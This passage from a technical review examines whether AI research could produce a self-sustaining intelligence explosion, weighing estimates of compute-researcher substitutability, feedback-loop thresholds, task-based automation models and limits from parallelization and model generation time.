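|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

σ is hard to estimate from small changes in one input. If the laboratory hires 10 percent more researchers, effort rises 4.9 percent with the Cobb-Douglas form and 4.4 percent with a σ of 0.2. If both inputs increase tenfold, effort rises tenfold for any σ. Data from a period in which researchers and computing power grew together can therefore fit all four rows of the table, even though the rows give very different forecasts for a period in which only one input grows.

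The row for 0.83 corresponds to a calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses a ρ of −0.2. With that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The limit depends on the starting weights as well as on σ. If computing power has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the same formula gives a limit of 7.6.

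The Cobb-Douglas form also reduces the returns to adding researchers alone, even though it sets no limit. If computing power has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, research effort grows only a third as fast as the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill calculate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this cuts the effective returns to about a third, which would lower their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

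Besiroglu and colleagues tested their Cobb-Douglas assumption by adding a term for the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and computing power. If σ is 1, the coefficient on this term should be zero. Their estimates of σ are close to 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. But the test relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether the two inputs are strong complements. It also considers only the size of the final training run, and a skilled team may be able to reach a given score with a smaller final run but still need many experiments to learn how.

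### Four laboratories and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, the constant-elasticity function implies that

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of computing power. The price of computing power fell steeply over the period while wages did not. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, σ is high.

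Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a commercial database and wages from financial statements where these existed, and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. For p, they used the rental price of the chips each company probably had at the time. They assumed AI systems did no research before 2025, and leaving out 2024 hardly changed the results.

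Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.66, accounting for their uncertainty about the data.

A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it near the scale of the best current models. As those models grow, each test needs more computation. The second version of the model therefore replaces computing power as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, x·E/T, where T is training compute and x reflects how far researchers can rely on smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers appear to be strong complements.

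A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, the price of computing power relative to wages falls to a tenth of its initial level. The laboratory's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute both grow 1,000-fold. Computing power per researcher has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 10² is 100, σ is 2.

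The computing input can instead be measured by the number of near-frontier experiments. Each experiment now uses 1,000 times as much computation at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The laboratory can still run the same number of experiments as before, but it has ten times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. A 100-fold price rise has reduced this ratio tenfold, and since 100^0.5 is 10, σ is 0.5.

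In both calculations, the laboratory's spending on computing power has grown tenfold relative to its wage bill. If the input is defined as computing power, which got cheaper, the growing share of spending means that the laboratory is substituting it for other inputs. If the input is defined as frontier experiments, which got more expensive, the growing share means that the laboratory cannot easily do without them. The answer therefore depends on how the input is defined. The two definitions would give the same σ only if spending shares had stayed constant, in which case σ would be 1.

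For the frontier experiments estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year. The regression also controls for training compute, which therefore predicts research compute perfectly. This partly explains the R² of 0.98, and it leaves only the variation in headcount to show how companies respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

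The one-third ratio comes from OpenAI's reported spending in 2024, which Epoch AI gives as $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute. But much of what companies call training is experimentation. The final runs of released models took only about a tenth of R&D compute spending at OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate shares of 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. The rest of R&D compute thus cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs.

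An incorrect ratio does not affect the estimates of σ if it stays constant within each company, because the regression includes a separate constant for each. A changing ratio can alter both estimates. If research compute at the invented laboratory had really grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, both versions would give a σ of 1. If it had grown 10,000-fold, the baseline would give 3 and the version with experiments zero. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, so their figures cannot show whether the ratio changed.

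The baseline estimate is based on better data but is less stable than it first appears. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that the inputs are complements, while the baseline implies that they are substitutes. With a standard error of 0.12, the 0.89 estimate is also compatible with the Cobb-Douglas form. The estimates for frontier experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks, though the fixed ratio affects all of them.

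One argument favors the version with experiments. If raw computing power were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not change the estimated response to prices, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the baseline, but it does not establish the alternative. Prices fell and training runs grew throughout the period, so 27 observations can hardly separate their effects. Both versions may also be partly right, if some improvements need testing at full scale and others do not.

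Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in 2026. Like Ho and Whitfill, they favor a randomized experiment, but theirs would vary labor as well as computing power. It might use AI agents as the labor to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

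The answers could distinguish the forms even if nobody knows the weights. With the Cobb-Douglas form, the effect of doubling both inputs is the product of the effects of doubling each one alone. In the example with equal weights, doubling either input raises effort by a factor of 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.41 is 2. With a σ of 0.2, doubling either input raises effort by a factor of only 1.17. The product is then 1.37, while doubling both still raises effort by a factor of 2. Managers' answers would be guesses, but the gap between 1.37 and 2 is large enough for even rough guesses to be informative.

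## When AI systems do part of the research

So far the model has treated research effort as an outside input. Laboratories hire people and buy chips, and the knowledge stock grows in response. Once AI systems do some of the research, effort also depends on the stock, because better methods produce more capable systems, which help find the next methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, their term for progress that speeds up while the number of researchers and the quantity of hardware stay the same.

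An intelligence explosion requires more than useful AI. A system that doubles every researcher's productivity speeds up progress once, but progress then slows again as ideas get harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even if machines had that ability.

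### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the capability of the best AI systems and R research effort, which now includes work by AI. The growth rate of A is still

g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Suppose that A rises by 1 percent while training compute stays constant. Capability then rises by ε_C percent, where ε_C is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. Each percent of capability raises research effort by ε_R percent, so R rises by ε_R·ε_C percent and R^λ by λ times as much. At the same time A^(−β) falls by β percent, because further progress has become harder. The growth rate increases if the gain is larger than the loss:

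λ·ε_R·ε_C > β, or r·ε_R·ε_C > 1

The returns to research effort, the response of effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency must therefore multiply to more than 1. This product does not depend on the scale used to measure capability, because a new scale that doubled every percentage change in C would double ε_C and halve ε_R.

A loop below the threshold still lowers the difficulty parameter from β to β·(1 − r·ε_R·ε_C). With β = 1, constant human effort and r·ε_R·ε_C = 0.5, each doubling of the stock takes 41 percent longer than the last, whereas without the loop it would take twice as long as the last.

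Cunningham and colleagues also describe slower loops, in which capable systems earn money that pays for more chips and data. These loops could make progress accelerate even if the research loop alone could not, but only if the amount of hardware keeps growing.

### What one index point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 in the condition. They calculate it by dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor by the logarithm of research effort's. They take the efficiency figure, a threefold yearly gain, from the 2024 study of language models, and assume that research effort also triples each year because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate.

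The model defines capability, C, as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one index point is one unit of ln C. A regression of the index on the logarithm of training compute has a slope of about 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. The model assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much, which gives an ε_C of 6.5. The two effects can differ if the value of new methods depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

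With these values, ε_R must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks) said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, and the product in the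 condition is 0.56.

This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that they consider very likely too high, and it concerns a different model from the one at the end of the 16-point interval. It also describes people's work, which is only part of research effort. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses Ho's guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which raises r to 2.1.

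| Assumption | Gain per index point | Gain needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, r = 1 | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Twofold productivity | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold productivity of people, who have a weight of one third | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold productivity, r = 2.1 | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

In the first three rows, the loop is well below the threshold, but using a different published figure for efficiency is enough to put it above. The average over 16 points may also hide a steep rise in the gain per point. If the first 12 points had raised productivity by 50 percent and the last four had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those last four would have raised it by about 25 percent, far more than the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more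 than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

A second way to estimate ε_R uses research spending instead of self-assessment. It treats AI labor as C^γ·K, where K is inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, and γ is the value of better systems relative to more copies of them. If laboratories minimize costs, ε_R equals γ times inference's share of research spending. Older work on trading training compute for inference compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. With r = 1 and ε_C = 6.5, meeting the condition would then require spending between half and all of the research budget on inference.

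The share of research done by AI systems is unknown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so the feedback loop through coding agents must have been weak at the beginning of the year, however strong it is now.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones derives a similar rule for research in any field. He is not the Jones of the growth model. In the short run, making machines 1 percent better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by 1 percent times machines' share of research spending. As machines improve, their tasks become cheap and spending shifts to the tasks that people still do, so each further improvement helps less. When machines take over new tasks, their share of spending rises.

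### Measured effects on research speed

Few studies have directly measured how much AI speeds up research, and the best-designed one is old. In that trial, which METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Allowing AI made them slower. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4-fold to twofold.

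Anthropic has published figures on its own research. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 models.

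The most relevant figure is probably the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

None of these numbers is ε_R. Writing code is only one part of research, and if it took 30 percent of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast would shorten the project by only about a quarter. The overall gain from using AI also doesn't show how much came from the latest improvement in capability. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring this with a randomized trial, which could give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research they complete.

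### More tasks or more output per task

Tadepalli objects to treating AI's contribution as a single quantity. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to copies of a weak model.

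In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks, none of which is dispensable. AI can improve by doing a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by producing more output per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do, which is efficiency. Each kind of improvement runs into a limit without the other. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labor, measured in researchers. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research effort R can exceed neither

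L/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)) nor L + X

With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, AI that can do half of all tasks can raise research effort at most 5.9-fold, however cheap it becomes, because people still have to do the other half. At 90 percent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. A second limit applies when AI can do almost every task but is in short supply. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more can at most double its effort, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks as AI becomes able to do them.

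Progress accelerates in the long run only if both limits rise fast enough. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, each of which must exceed 1. They are the number of times AI labor doubles, and the number of times the first limit doubles, when research input doubles along a steady path:

efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R

capability returns = g_a/((1−σ)·g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of output per unit of inference compute, g_a is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli ran 200,000 trials, each time varying all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges.

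| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

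The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, and it is also the less certain input. The baseline for efficiency growth, 0.92 a year in logarithms or 2.5-fold, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with openly available models. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, this estimate gives 3.2-fold growth a year and efficiency returns of 1.36. At the other extreme, the gains in language-model training that do not depend on scale amount to only 9 percent a year and would give returns of 0.1.

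Because the baseline is so close to 1, moderate changes in the rate of efficiency growth decide the outcome. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

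The estimated efficiency returns also depend on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose number grew about 2.4-fold a year. If experimental compute also counts, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. Tadepalli includes this growth rate as the upper end of a range, but the model itself leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of it could stop a loop that passes both tests.

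The estimate for capability is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli infers the share of automated tasks from METR's time horizon. If AI can do all tasks up to a certain length, and the distribution of work across longer tasks has a Pareto tail, every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli puts this fraction at 60 percent, based on 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The tasks that took longer than four hours determine the result, and there are only 15 of them. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards instead reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

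Anthropic's figures on autonomous work allow a rough check. If AI's share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, the share not done by AI fell from 99 to 74 percent, a logarithmic rate of 0.70 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 2.5. Using 0.70 in the same formula, and attributing the same 46 percent of progress to software, gives capability returns of 0.96. This shows that capability could also be the factor that holds research back, but it does not refute the higher figure, because staff may delegate less than AI could do and the data cover only five months at one company.

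Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly research responds to better AI now, when people do much of the work, and find the feedback loop too weak to produce acceleration. Tadepalli calculates where the process would end up once AI had taken over most tasks, if the growth rates of recent years reflect lasting returns, and finds acceleration about as likely as not in simulations. These findings are compatible, because a loop that is too weak today could still lead to acceleration once AI does most of the work.

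### If AI did all the research

Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people. Chan and colleagues consider the case in which none remain. If research labor consists entirely of AI systems running on a fixed supply of computing power, a doubling of A doubles the number of researchers that the hardware can support. Effort R is then proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes

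dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. In terms of the earlier condition, ε_R·ε_C has risen to 1.

To see how quickly this could happen, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires 8.5 doublings, and nine of them take

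4.5·(1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

after which five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now.

The timing depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. Halving both leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is also implausibly high. If it were 0.9 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would slow from the start. Chan and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration that ignores limits on computing power and data.

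Automating research would also cause an initial jump in the rate of progress, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. Even with strong duplication of effort, such as a λ of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about eight times as fast. Whether that burst then gathered speed or faded would depend on r.

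The threshold of 1 applies only if A is in units of research labor. Suppose an analyst uses the odds of a correct answer on some benchmark as A and finds an r of 2. If doubling those odds adds only 20 percent to the research that AI systems can do, effort rises with A to the power of 0.263. The product of r and this exponent is about 0.53, so the loop is too weak despite the high r. The analyst can't compare an r based on scores with 1 without measuring how much more research AI systems can do when their scores rise.

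Inference efficiency comes closest to the right unit, but it doesn't capture AI systems becoming better researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) remarks that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Narrow progress and broad progress

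Research on algorithms may need only a few of the abilities that people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so an acceleration could be confined to programming, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, while progress elsewhere continued at its old pace.

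Broad capability also accelerates, but only if its response to algorithmic efficiency does not weaken too quickly. For example, if each additional percent of efficiency raised the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 percent but reduced broad capability's response to further gains by 0.5 percent, broad capability would grow more slowly even as research sped up. This could happen if broad capability depended on data that better algorithms cannot supply.

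A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate the effects of AI progress. Scores on an index made up mostly of programming and mathematics could accelerate without much effect on the economy, while scores on an index of general abilities might barely change even as AI systems became much better at AI research. The Epoch index mixes many subjects, so how much a one-point gain helps research depends on which subjects it came from.

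Even good scores on research tasks are weak evidence for a feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues mention debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete but GPT-6 cannot.

In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. They would therefore have looked better than people in a test with a small budget and worse in one with a large budget. The agents' results come from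 a single run, so the point at which their progress levelled off may not be typical.

AI might also speed up one part of research until another part limits progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but cannot help with the other. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them very likely. During a growth spurt, the data would look like the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

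Ord warns that a time horizon, which has no upper limit, could in principle become infinite and show only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection. That system might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples, and later systems might solve harder problems with less computing power. On a bounded test, AI that had solved every problem would show no further progress, however fast it was improving elsewhere.

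### Computing power, parallel work and time

A shortage of computing power could stop the feedback loop even if AI did all the thinking. With the Cobb-Douglas form and a fixed supply of experimental compute, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r already fall below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude from the work of Whitfill and Wu that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unsettled whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

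A fixed supply of training compute could be just as restrictive. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T)·T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 adds nothing, because the new methods need more compute than anyone has. Past methods were biased towards large scales, as Gundlach and colleagues showed, but that may be because laboratories expected their computing power to keep growing. Faced with a fixed supply, people or AI systems might look for methods that work well at smaller scales, as academic laboratories already do.

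In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the assumption that λ is constant. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up without limit. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds.

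AI research has similar sequences, since a training run consists partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. A million researchers are also useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems have an advantage in this, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But identical copies also share their biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

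Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort can work usefully in parallel. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology, growth accelerates later and less sharply. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making it keep rising. In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. No one has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to improve NanoGPT and observing when extra agents stop helping.

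Ord objects that the differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it has a minimum above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

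In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take three years and nine months, but after that speed doubles every three months. That is 16-fold growth a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate stays constant.

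The same limit affects the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. They acknowledge that large training runs currently take three months or more. To keep up with that pace, each new model would have to be about 64 times as good as the last by their measure of software quality, or developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest the second option as a possible workaround but do not know how far it can go.

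Ord expects growth to speed up as AI shortens the generation time, settle at a faster exponential rate once that time cannot shrink further, and eventually level off. The early part of this path would also fit the explosive equation well, so a few years of rising growth rates would be consistent with either path. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.
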